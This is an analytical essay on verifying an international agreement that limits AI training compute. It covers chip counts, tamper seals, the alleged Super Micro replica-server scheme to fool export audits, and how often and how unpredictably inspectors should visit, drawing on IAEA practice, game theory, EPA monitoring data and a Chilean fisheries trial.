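Inspectors could go further and cut open a handful of chips to look for hidden changes. Ansari describes an audit framework by Brundage and colleagues whose highest level includes destroying hardware samples, though Brundage and colleagues did not yet consider that level feasible. The cost of the chips is no obstacle for a site with billions of dollars' worth of hardware. At the price Scher and colleagues give, about $31,000 each, destroying ten would cost roughly $310,000.

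### Seals, cameras and broken chips

To keep their count accurate after they leave, inspectors can put seals on the servers that show whether anyone has opened them, and cameras over the racks and exits. In the 2026 *Summary* of the scheme from MIRI, the research institute where Scher and Thiergart did the work, inspectors also examine chips for tampering and audit the site's security. The *Summary* compares these visits to those under the START nuclear treaty.

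Scher and Thiergart recommend cameras and controls at the perimeter where inspectors' routine visits would be too infrequent for them to notice that someone had moved chips and used them elsewhere. They also suggest gathering chips into fewer data centres, without changing who owns them, so that there are fewer exits to watch. Seals and cameras help detect tampering but do not prevent it, so their value depends on the response to a broken seal.

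Seals will also break often because technicians need to repair servers. If 2% of chips failed each year, a state with a million chips would write off 20,000 a year, and it could report working chips as dead and send them to a hidden site. To prevent this, the host could keep every failed chip in a sealed cage until inspectors had confirmed that it was dead and watched its destruction. The registry that Ansari describes tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction.

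### The replica servers

No inspector has yet counted AI chips under a treaty, but American companies and officials have tried to check on exported ones. US law forbids selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. When such chips go to a buyer in another country, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send an official to confirm that they arrived and are still there, an end-use check called a post-shipment verification. Manufacturers also audit their customers.

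In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with diverting servers to China and deceiving both kinds of inspector. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme. A company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1, ordered the servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan. Company-1 then had them repacked in unmarked boxes and sent to China. It bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them went to China in a few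 weeks of spring 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying. According to the indictment text in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, the defendants also exchanged draft answers containing false information and pressed compliance staff to approve shipments.

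The indictment covers three inspections. For an audit in late 2024, Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor from Super Micro's own staff.

A stricter audit followed in August 2025. Prosecutors say the real servers were in China by then, so the defendants filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working replicas. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, reports that Sun planned for about 100 workers, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus from the hotel. The audit covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. According to Scannell (2026), in *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*, the auditor was allegedly elsewhere, being entertained at Company-1's expense, and Sun supplied photos and videos of the replicas. When Sun reported that the audit had gone smoothly, Liaw allegedly replied "That's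 spectacular!" and placed new orders within days.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent its own inspector. Sun and a broker allegedly brought out some of the same replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, and packed the machines in Super Micro boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Gerut writes that during the visit Sun allegedly called himself "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered the inspector's questions. The Department of Justice describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether the inspector was deceived.

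These remain largely allegations. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls, and will be sentenced in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Even after the plea, Constantin reports the replicas only as a claim in the indictment. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Liaw's trial had been postponed after a grand jury subpoenaed Super Micro for documents that his lawyer argued could help the defence. Super Micro says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. Singapore is separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

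Neither the Department of Justice nor Gerut says how much notice Company-1 got before any of the visits. The alleged preparations show only that it was enough. If two people needed half an hour to unpack, label and place one replica, 100 people could have prepared 2,107 of them in about 21 working hours, or roughly three days. Obtaining the replicas probably took longer. By December the replicas already existed and needed only new labels, so much shorter notice might have been enough.

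### Testing what the host did not choose

If the allegations are true, the August audit was very easy to fool, and a small improvement would have exposed the scheme. Fakes are hard to find by sampling when they make up only 1% of the chips, but their share in these warehouses was apparently far higher. If even half of the 2,107 units were replicas, an auditor who picked five at random and switched them on would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one. The scheme worked because nobody tested the machines and the person who should have looked at them was not there, so *κ* was zero.

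A treaty inspector would face a more capable opponent than smugglers. Scher and Thiergart plan for states that might spend billions of dollars on evading the rules, and such a state could build better replicas. But to pass a test that runs it, a replica has to calculate as fast as the real chip. The easiest way to build one that fast is to use a real chip, and then the host would gain nothing by hiding the original.

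This test is hard to run on servers stored in boxes, because a warehouse has no racks, cooling or heavy power supply. Inspectors could bring a portable power supply and test a few servers one at a time. Or the agreement could require owners to keep spare chips at data centres, where inspectors can plug them in.

The inspectors must also choose the units themselves, after they arrive. If the host knows the sample a day ahead, it needs only 300 genuine servers to pass, however many it has sold. The inspectors could number every position on the floor plan and choose positions by rolling dice in front of the host, which would also prevent the host from claiming that they had targeted particular servers.

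Inspectors should sample in both directions. They should pick chips from the registry and look for them on the floor, to find any that have gone missing. They should also pick chips on the floor and look them up in the registry, to find any that the host never declared. An inspector who works only from the host's list would miss a whole row of undeclared servers.

The auditor's absence also suggests some inexpensive rules. Inspectors should work at least in pairs, take their own photographs and accept no hospitality from the host. They should also review the site's camera footage from the days before they arrived. The best evidence in the Super Micro case came from surveillance cameras that recorded the alleged preparations, when the people in the warehouse did not expect to be watched.

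A location check on the genuine servers would have made the warehouse display irrelevant. A computer at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari expects software versions soon and cites an estimate that setting up several dozen such computers and running them for several years would cost less than $1 million. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious, because a state that extracts a chip's key can make another device answer in the chip's place. The method could still help against smugglers now, and treaty inspectors could use it to decide which chips to look at first.

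Export controls need stronger checks because they currently depend so much on what buyers declare. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* makes this criticism and notes that Congress raised the bureau's budget by 23% for 2026, with money set aside for semiconductor enforcement. More officials would help only if they switch on the servers they inspect.

### Counting every site on one date

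A state can cheat with real chips even if the tests at each site are perfect. Suppose it declares 10,000 chips at each of three sites but has secretly moved 10,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors visit the first site on Monday, the second on Wednesday and the third on Friday. Between the Monday and Friday visits, the state trucks the first site's 10,000 chips, in about 1,250 servers, to the third site. The servers are genuine and work, so all three counts match the declaration.

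If inspectors count all three sites at the same time, they will find the state 10,000 chips short, whatever the labels show. If they count only two at once and the state has time to move chips before they arrive, it can fill both sites, and the count will show only that it owns 20,000.

Counting the chips at 20 sites simultaneously, with ten inspectors at each, would take 200 inspectors, about twice the number the OPCW employs for the whole world. The parties could borrow staff for one full count at the start of the agreement, when the baseline matters most, and repeat it rarely.

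Inspectors could require every site to submit a list of its chips and their positions as of the same hour, before anyone there knows which sites they will visit. A chip later found at the wrong site would not match the list. The host could get around this by switching labels, so the inspectors would also need to check the chips' electronic identities. They could also tag each server they test, using tags that tear when peeled off. The tag should go on the machine rather than the box. If Super Micro's auditors had tagged the replicas in August, the Commerce Department's inspector might have recognised them in December.

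The lists also let the inspectors check that the chips at the last count, plus arrivals, minus removals, equal the chips there now. The IAEA does similar accounts for nuclear material, but much of that material is powder or liquid, and measurement errors always leave some doubt about a small gap. Chips can be counted exactly, so if 40 are missing, the host has to produce them, their remains, or a record of where they went that inspectors can check at the destination.

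## Deciding how often to inspect

A chip count is correct on the day inspectors make it. How soon they must return depends on what the host could do with the chips in the meantime and how long the other parties would need to respond.

### The response window

The response window is the time the other parties have to respond to a violation before it gives the violator a decisive advantage. In that time, inspectors must find the violation, governments must decide what to do, and their response must take effect.

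Suppose the window is 12 months, the governments take one month to decide, and the response takes two months to work. That leaves nine months for detection. If one visit were certain to expose the violation, visits nine months apart would be just frequent enough, since the worst case is a violation that starts the day after the inspectors leave. If exposing it might take three visits, the inspectors would have to come every three months.

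The same rule appears in the American debate over the 1987 missile treaty. A text in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* describes the aim as detecting militarily significant violations "in time to respond as necessary". The Foreign Service Journal (2009) raises the question of whether the parties to any agreement have remedies that could reverse the damage in time.

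Ifft, in a working paper for the Deep Cuts arms control project, judges that responding to violations has probably been the weakest part of verification, and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. More visits cannot make up for a weak response. In the example above, a year of diplomatic argument would use up the whole window even if inspectors found the violation on its first day. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what would trigger a response to a violation of a compute agreement. Rules that fix the consequence in advance, such as an automatic shutdown after a refused visit, shorten the decision and leave the time saved for inspectors to use.

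### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The IAEA schedules inspections according to how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into weapon parts. The 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear weapon, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. It also estimates the "conversion time", which is how long the state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. The time to detect a theft should roughly match the conversion time, and the agency plans its inspections around the resulting deadlines, which it calls timeliness goals.

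| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxides and other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The estimates assume the worst case, in which the state has already built its workshops, practised with dummy material and made the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. The agency may accept longer deadlines where it has concluded that a state has no hidden nuclear material or activities.

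Even so, the deadlines are looser than the rule. A state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could have its weapon parts ready about three weeks before the one-month deadline. Practice may be looser still, since the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2017) reports that the agency's overall evaluations put more emphasis on whether inspectors had accounted for the full quantity of material than on whether they had done so on time. Those priorities would suit a compute agreement badly, because an accurate account of a training run that finished last year may come too late to be useful.

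The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary describes plans for a whole state, in which a target can specify the probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. A compute agreement would likewise need to specify a significant amount of compute, a deadline for detection and a probability of meeting it. It could also be as pessimistic as the IAEA and assume that a violator already has its code, data and staff ready and needs only time on the chips.

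### How much training fits between two visits

It is easy to calculate how long a set of chips needs to complete a given amount of computation. MIRI's November 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day. They reach 10^24 FLOP in about 3 days, 10^25 in about 29 days, and 10^27 in eight years.

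If inspectors come every 90 days, the same chips can perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP between visits. That is 30 times the lowest proposed ceiling and 3% of the highest. A designer can also turn the sum around and ask how few chips could complete a forbidden run before the inspectors return:

| Gap between visits | H100s needed to reach 10^24 FLOP | To reach 10^25 FLOP | To reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
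| 1 day | 29,000 | 290,000 | 29 million |
| 1 week | 4,200 | 42,000 | 4.2 million |
| 30 days | 970 | 9,700 | 970,000 |
| 90 days | 320 | 3,200 | 320,000 |
| 1 year | 80 | 800 | 80,000 |

These figures somewhat overstate how much time inspectors have. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The MIRI draft counts each 8-bit operation in full, and its examples assume 8-bit training at 50% utilisation. At that speed, 10,000 H100s pass 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. A cautious inspection schedule should assume the 8-bit speed.

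MIRI's other limits leave even less time. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s take 7 hours to reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, and 42 minutes to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which a run needs approval. Nobody can enforce limits like these with periodic visits. The draft instead requires continuous verification at every declared site, which is meant to show what the chips are doing. Parties must also update their register of where the chips are at least every 90 days.

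With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, periodic visits look much more practical. Even at a site with 100,000 H100s, inspectors visiting quarterly would have two or three chances to catch a run of that size in progress.

But the operator's total carries over from one visit to the next. The operator could save a half-trained model, run permitted work during the visit and resume training after the inspectors left. This would work even if visits were closer together than the time needed to reach the ceiling. Inspectors therefore have to account for everything the chips did since the last visit, which requires records that the operator cannot rewrite. The IAEA faces a similar problem and distinguishes an "abrupt" diversion of material from a "protracted" one that takes a little at a time.

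The right interval will also change. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If the parties lowered their ceiling to match, a 90-day gap would have to shrink to 30 days after one year and 10 days after two. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the FLOP needed by a factor of 7.2, which would shorten a 90-day gap to less than two weeks. In urgent cases, the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body change the FLOP limits immediately, for up to 30 days, without the Executive Council's agreement. The parties could extend that power to inspection frequency.

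These calculations give the time to a breach, not the response window. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, so one more would hardly give its owner a decisive advantage. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling low to leave a buffer. The IAEA can specify how much plutonium matters and how long the remaining work on a weapon would take. There are no agreed equivalents for compute, so any estimate of the response window has to come from a model of how AI development would proceed.

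### Gan's model of the agreement clock

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) is the most explicit attempt to work out how often to inspect. Gan imagines two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that have paused the development of more capable AI. If the follower secretly resumes work while the leader stays paused, it needs 12 months to catch up. Catching up takes longer than six months because 81% of the follower's progress at first comes from picking up the leader's ideas, and fewer of those remain as the gap closes. The leader's response window is therefore 12 months, less the time it needs to restart its own programme.

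The window shrinks as the pause goes on because both countries keep adding chips. In the model, their compute doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause catches up in 8.6 months. After two years it needs only 5.7, even though the visible gap between the two countries' AI has not changed. A fixed deadline for finding violations can therefore become too long to be useful, even if inspectors always meet it. Suppose the agreement requires inspectors to find violations within a year. If a violation begins in month 12 and they find it ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower has already overtaken the leader.

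Gan then asks how much monitoring would keep both countries honest, and whether they would pay for it.

**The chance of detection.** Monitoring produces proof of a secret programme at random moments, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance that no finding arrives within a window of *w* months is e^(−*mw*), so the detection probability is

1 − e^(−*mw*)

Each country gets 2.5 points if both comply and 1.0 if both race. Each is tempted to cheat because a country that cheats undetected gets 3.2, while the compliant country gets 0.6. If the compliant country detects the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0, as in a race. Its threat to restart is believable because it would rather get 1.0 than 0.6.

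Cheating yields 3.2 if it escapes detection, which has probability e^(−*mw*), and 1.0 otherwise. Complying yields 2.5, so cheating is no better on average if the chance of escaping detection is at most (2.5 − 1.0) / (3.2 − 1.0), or 68%. The inspectors therefore need at least a 32% chance of finding the violation in time. With a 12-month window, that takes a rate of at least *m* = 0.0319 findings a month, at which the average wait for a finding is about 31 months.

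**The maximum.** Monitoring costs each country 27 points multiplied by *m*. A country gains 1.5 points from cooperating instead of racing, so it will accept at most 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. The agreement can work only while

0.383 / *w* ≤ *m* ≤ 0.056

where 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2 / 1.5.

The minimum rises as the window shrinks. It meets the maximum when the window is down to 6.89 months, which in Gan's example is 18.9 months into the pause. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but doing so would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

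Each month the leader needs to restart after a finding shortens the agreement by about four months. A one-month delay moves the last workable date from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and a two-month delay moves it to month 10.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would work until month 31.8, but if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start.

Nobody should plan a treaty around month 18.9. The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values given to survival and to strategic control. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. Reasonable changes move the answer a long way:

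- If the leader would win 55% of the control in a race instead of half, the last workable date falls to month 10.8.
- If the follower has as much compute as the leader and is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the assumed cost no agreement can start.
- If a race is as dangerous as in the scenario the model draws on, with an 80% chance of catastrophe, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then the leader would rather stay behind than restart the race, so a threat to restart deters nobody.

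The definition of the window is also debatable. Gan treats being overtaken as the loss of the leader's position, but in the main example, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause would still be first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The 12-month window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the country holding it could coerce the other. The model also assumes that every finding is true and that everyone accepts it. Earlier disputes over arms control give little reason to expect this.

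The direction of the effects seems more robust. As long as both countries keep adding chips, the same lead gives less time, so an inspection schedule that was adequate when they signed becomes inadequate later. The parties could inspect more often or slow the growth in chips. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council may limit how many AI chips the parties produce each year. Such a limit would probably do more for a long agreement than doubling the number of inspectors.

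### Deterring cheats and reassuring rivals

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating in Gan's model because the violator in it is a calculating government that would lose a good deal if the agreement collapsed. If that government cheats anyway, because it miscalculates or values a lead more than Gan assumes, it has a 68% chance of going undetected, which seems high for an agreement about dangerous technology.

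Krass, writing for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, in 1985, gave verification two purposes, deterring violations and building confidence in the treaty, and warned that they can conflict. For inspection frequency, the main difference is the price. A government that wants assurance will ask how likely a secret programme is to succeed if one exists, whatever the other side's motives. To hold that chance to a level *β*, Gan's formula requires

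*m* ≥ ln(1/*β*) / *w*

To limit a violator's chance of success to 10% over a 12-month window, *m* has to be about 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. Each country would lose about 5.2 points to monitoring at that rate, to protect a gain of 1.5. The most monitoring that either would accept gives a detection probability of only 49%, even at the start of the pause, when the window is longest. The burden of monitoring would have to fall by about 70% for 90% detection to be acceptable.

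The IAEA also uses widely different detection probabilities when it plans how many items to sample: 90% where it wants a high level and 20% where a low one is enough. This is a precedent for deliberately setting a modest target, although it may not reassure a government worried about losing control of AI.

A harsher penalty would reduce the amount of inspection needed for deterrence. In the example, the only consequence of getting caught is that the agreement ends. If the other parties could impose a further loss of one point on the violator, the necessary detection probability would fall from 32% to 22%. A penalty doesn't improve assurance, however, because it doesn't make a secret programme easier to find. Negotiators may disagree about how often to inspect because they disagree about whether the inspections are for deterrence or assurance.

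### From findings to visits

A finding in Gan's model is proof of a violation, and most visits would not produce one even at a site that was cheating. Suppose that each visit to a cheating site exposes the violation half the time. The inspectors then need two visits for every finding. If the visits come at random times, the model's figures turn into the following numbers of visits a year to each site:

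| Start of the violation | Response window | Visits a year to deter | Visits a year for 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 12 months | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Month 12 | 8.6 months | 1.1 | 6.4 |
| Month 24 | 5.7 months | 1.6 | 9.6 |

These figures don't include time to respond. If the parties need two months to act, a 12-month window leaves ten months for detection, and a 90% chance of detection takes 5.5 visits a year instead of 4.6.

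The numbers apply to each site because the violator chooses where to cheat. Inspecting a country with 50 declared data centres would take about 230 visits a year for 90% detection and fewer than 40 for deterrence. If each visit took ten people a week and each inspector could spend 20 weeks a year in the field, 230 visits would require 115 inspectors for this one country, more than the OPCW has for the whole world.

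More visits also mean more false alarms. The IAEA usually designs its statistical tests so that no more than 5% of them wrongly indicate missing material. At that rate, 230 visits a year to compliant sites would produce 11 or 12 false alarms. Somebody would have to investigate each one while the two governments wondered whether it was real. Improving the tests may be better than adding visits. If inspectors could raise the chance that a visit exposes cheating from 50% to 90%, they would need only 2.6 visits a year to each site instead of 4.6.

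The assumed 50% chance of detection per visit depends on what evidence a violation leaves behind. With 4.6 random one-day visits a year, inspectors have about a 4% chance of being on site during a three-day training run and a 31% chance during a 29-day run. To detect short runs, they must rely almost entirely on evidence that survives until the next visit. Without it, no practical number of visits would give a 90% chance of detection.

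The calculation also assumes that each visit has an independent chance of detecting a violation, which may be too optimistic. If half of all violations were so clumsy that any visit would expose them, and the other half so well hidden that none would, ten visits would detect the same 50% of violations as one. Replicas like those alleged in the Super Micro case could pass any number of visits that repeated the same weak test. Inspectors should therefore vary what they test from one visit to the next, and sometimes send people who have not seen the site before. Unpredictable dates also help, though not against replicas like these.

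Finally, a violator can cheat away from the sites being inspected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a system's chance of detecting a violation is roughly that of its weakest part, because a rational violator will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught. If visits would expose 90% of violations at declared sites, but intelligence would find only 20% of hidden data centres in time, the overall chance of detection is close to 20%. The rule is approximate, since a hidden data centre costs money and some violators might accept a higher risk of being caught to avoid building one. But once it is clearly harder to cheat at declared sites, more visits there add very little, and the inspectorate would do better to spend the money looking for hidden chips.

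## Choosing the dates so that they cannot be predicted

Suppose inspectors visit a data centre four times a year, about 91 days apart, on dates that everyone knows. An operator that starts a 30-day training run the morning after the inspectors leave will finish it two months before they return, so they will not see it running.

Now suppose the inspectors still come four times a year on average, but every day has the same chance of a visit. The chance that at least one visit falls within a given 30 days is

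1 − e^(−4 × 30/365) = 1 − e^(−0.33) ≈ 28%

The inspectors travel just as much as before, but the chance of catching the run in progress rises from zero to more than one in four.

The difference is much larger for an operator that pauses the job before each visit and resumes it afterwards. Pausing is easy because training software regularly saves the half-trained model in case of hardware failure. If the dates are known, an operator that pauses for a week around each visit can run a forbidden job for the other 48 weeks of the year. On 10,000 H100s that comes to about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, eleven times a ceiling of 10^25. If the visits are random, a job that runs for 48 weeks has only about a 2.5% chance of escaping every visit. Splitting a 30-day job into ten runs of three days leaves it exactly as exposed, because only the total running time matters.

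These figures hold only if the notice period is so short that the operator cannot pause the job before inspectors enter. They also apply only if the run leaves no evidence. If it does, inspectors will find it on a later visit, and the dates determine how long the violation lasts before then.

### The simplest inspection game

Game theorists have studied this second problem since at least the early 1980s. In the simplest version, a thorough inspection at the end of the year is certain to expose any violation. The inspectors also have one interim visit, which exposes any violation that has already begun. The operator chooses when to start a violation and tries to maximize the time before it is detected, while the inspectors try to minimize that time.

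If the operator knows that the interim visit is in the middle of the year, it can carry out a violation lasting six months, either from 1 January until the visit or from just after the visit until the end of the year.

To do better, the inspectors can choose a random date in such a way that no starting date is better than another. Let the year run from 0 to 1, and let *q*(*t*) be the probability density of a visit at time *t*. Consider an operator that is about to start at time *s* and wonders whether to wait one more day. Waiting costs it a day of violation. But if the visit happens to fall on that day, waiting saves the whole operation, which can then run for the rest of the year, a period of 1 − *s*. The cost and the benefit balance when *q*(*s*) × (1 − *s*) = 1, so the inspectors should use the density

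*q*(*t*) = 1/(1 − *t*)

With this density, the probabilities add up to 1 at *t* = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so the interim visit never comes later than 19 August. An operator that starts on that date runs for the rest of the year, which is 1/e of a year, or about 4.4 months. Every earlier starting date is equally good on average, so 4.4 months is the most that the operator can expect.

The operator can also guarantee itself the same average by starting on the first day with probability 1/e and otherwise picking a random later date, so no inspection schedule can lower it. The solution comes from Diamond's *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982), which covers any number of interim visits. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives the full derivation and a procedure for using it, in which the inspectors draw a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and visit when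 a fraction 1 − e^(−*u*) of the year has passed. If they draw 0.5, they visit on 24 May.

The benefit of choosing the inspection date at random depends on how likely each date is. If every day of the year were equally likely, an operator that began a violation on 1 January would still have six months on average before the inspection, and the randomness would gain the inspectors nothing.

| Interim visits a year | Longest delay with known, evenly spaced dates | Average delay with the best random dates |
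|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 2.6 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 1.8 months |
| 11 | 1 month | about 2 weeks |

With many visits, random dates roughly halve the delay. But the right-hand column gives averages, and individual violations can last much longer. With one interim visit, an operator that starts a violation at the end of May has a better than even chance of going undetected for just over seven months, because the visit has probably already taken place. If the other parties' response window is seven months, they would be safer with the known mid-year date, which never lets a violation go undetected for more than six months.

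Real inspections also miss violations. If the interim visit misses one with probability *β*, the best average delay becomes e^(−(1 − *β*)) of a year. At *β* = 0.5 that is 7.3 months, compared with 8 months for the best fixed date, which is then the end of April. Poor tests therefore remove most of the advantage of unpredictable dates.

False alarms can help an operator cheat by revealing that a visit has happened. In *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, Rothenstein and Zamir (2002) assume that the operator notices a visit only if the inspectors raise an alarm. An operator that is still complying therefore learns from a false alarm that the year's only interim visit is over, and it can start cheating at once. If the test never misses a violation, their formula shows that a false-alarm rate of 5% raises the average delay in detecting a violation by only a day or two. At a rate of 50% the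 delay is 5 months, and at 100% it is 6 months, the same as with a known date.

### When the host sees the inspectors

That last case is normal for a data centre. The host escorts the inspectors through the building, so it always knows when a visit has taken place, whether or not there is an alarm.

Randomness stops helping if the operator can observe the visits. Let *m* be the average date of the interim visit, as a fraction of the year. A violation that starts on 1 January goes undetected for *m* on average, and one that starts just after the inspectors leave goes undetected for 1 − *m* on average. At least one of these is half a year or more, however the inspectors choose the date. Avenhaus and Krieger accordingly find that evenly spaced fixed dates are optimal in this case. Avenhaus and Canty (2005), in *Playing for time*, analysed the version of the game in which both sides decide again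 after each visit.

Diamond's random dates are still useful for checks that the host cannot see, such as a close review of remote camera footage from selected days. They would be a bad choice for a series of visits that the host can see, because a single random number sets all the dates. With two interim visits, a host that knew the formula and saw the first team arrive on 20 March could calculate that the second would come on 24 August.

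If the tests work, a regular calendar of visible visits is as good as any other schedule for detecting violations that leave lasting evidence. The reason to visit data centres at random is that some violations don't leave such evidence, as when an operator pauses a job and deletes its traces. For these, inspectors need a schedule in which past visits give no information about the next one.

The simplest such schedule gives each site the same small chance of a visit every day, regardless of when earlier visits took place. With four visits a year on average, the daily chance is 4/365, or about 1.1%. Mathematicians call this process memoryless, and the gaps between visits follow an exponential distribution. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) shows that a planner can build something close to it with a small staff. In its example, five inspectors cover several sites, each of which should get a visit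 every five days on average. The paper's scheduling program rejects any plan whose gaps fail a statistical test for an exponential distribution.

A memoryless schedule is uneven. In any year, about 2% of sites would get no visit and about 5% would get eight or more. Every correction a manager was tempted to make would help the host predict the next date.

### Air monitors that ran one day in six

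The best field evidence on fixed calendars comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States. Federal law limits the concentration of fine particles in the air, and a county that exceeds the limit faces expensive controls on its factories. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) let many monitoring sites run only one day in six and published each year's calendar in advance.

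Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to compare pollution on monitored days with pollution on the other five days. The data covered 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. On average, the air was 1.6% dirtier on the days when the monitors were off. Zou found no such gap around sites that ran every day, or around monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. After a site closed, the gap between the days it would have run and the other days disappeared.

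The gap was more than 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual standard, and almost zero when the air had been clean. Polluters, or whoever coordinated them, seem to have used the calendar mainly when the county was at risk of failing the standard. Zou suspects local governments, which monitor and forecast air quality and can ask residents to drive less and save energy. They were about 10% more likely to issue such appeals on monitored days. This increase accounts for only about 100 of some 6,200 appeals, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

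The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later found a similar pattern in other data. Fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on the off days of sites that ran one day in three. Zou had found no significant gap at such sites and suggested that doubling the monitoring frequency might largely solve the problem. That suggestion now looks optimistic. Among the intermittent and other sites in the analysis that had worse air when they were offline, 18% would have failed the standard if that pollution had counted. The inspectors stress that their results do not prove deliberate cheating at any particular site.

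They named the published calendar as one possible cause, and the EPA agreed to restrict it to the monitoring agencies and their laboratories. This probably won't achieve much, because the local agencies that Zou suspects still receive the calendar, and anyone who knows that a monitor runs every third day can work out its schedule after seeing it run once.

Where an instrument can run all the time, as a camera or a power meter in a data centre can, continuous monitoring is a better solution because it leaves no dates to predict. According to EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year to run one day in six and $41,000 to run every day, so six times the coverage cost only about twice as much.

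### Fish markets in Chile

Zou could observe only one kind of schedule. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) compared several in a randomised trial with the Chilean government. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce, but vendors in outdoor markets sell it anyway. The researchers randomly chose which markets inspectors would visit, how often they would come, and whether they would follow a predictable schedule. Mystery shoppers tried to buy hake every day.

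The inspections reduced illegal sales but did not end them. Visits on a predictable schedule became less effective over time, as vendors learned the pattern and moved their sales to other days and markets. Vendors also found ways to sell hake during visits without paying a fine, most simply by hiding it and offering it to customers who asked. An earlier version of the study, *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018), reports that hiding was about 3.5 times as common where visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other arrangement. Some vendors also froze their fish, and under the predictable schedule freezing rose from 7.2% in the first half of the month to 10% in the second.

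More surprisingly, frequent visits worked less well than infrequent ones. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain this with a model in which vendors learn from each visit how likely another is and where the inspectors fail to look. After five visits, for example, a vendor will know if the inspectors never open the coolers at the back of the stall.

### From fish stalls to data centres

The fish vendors found and used the gaps in the schedule without an intelligence service, and the American polluters did so without anyone directing them all. A government that controls its data centres and tracks every foreign inspector should be able to do the same more easily. Zou's finding that the pollution gap widened near the legal limit probably carries over, because a state has little reason to study the inspectors' habits when it is far below its ceiling and a strong reason when it urgently needs another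 month of training.

These effect sizes do not carry over to data centres, where the gap could be close to 100% if a cheating operator knows the audit dates in advance. A county's pollution comes from thousands of sources, most of which cannot stop for a day, so a gap of 1.6% may reflect a large response by a few of them. By contrast, a training job has one operator, who can stop it within minutes.

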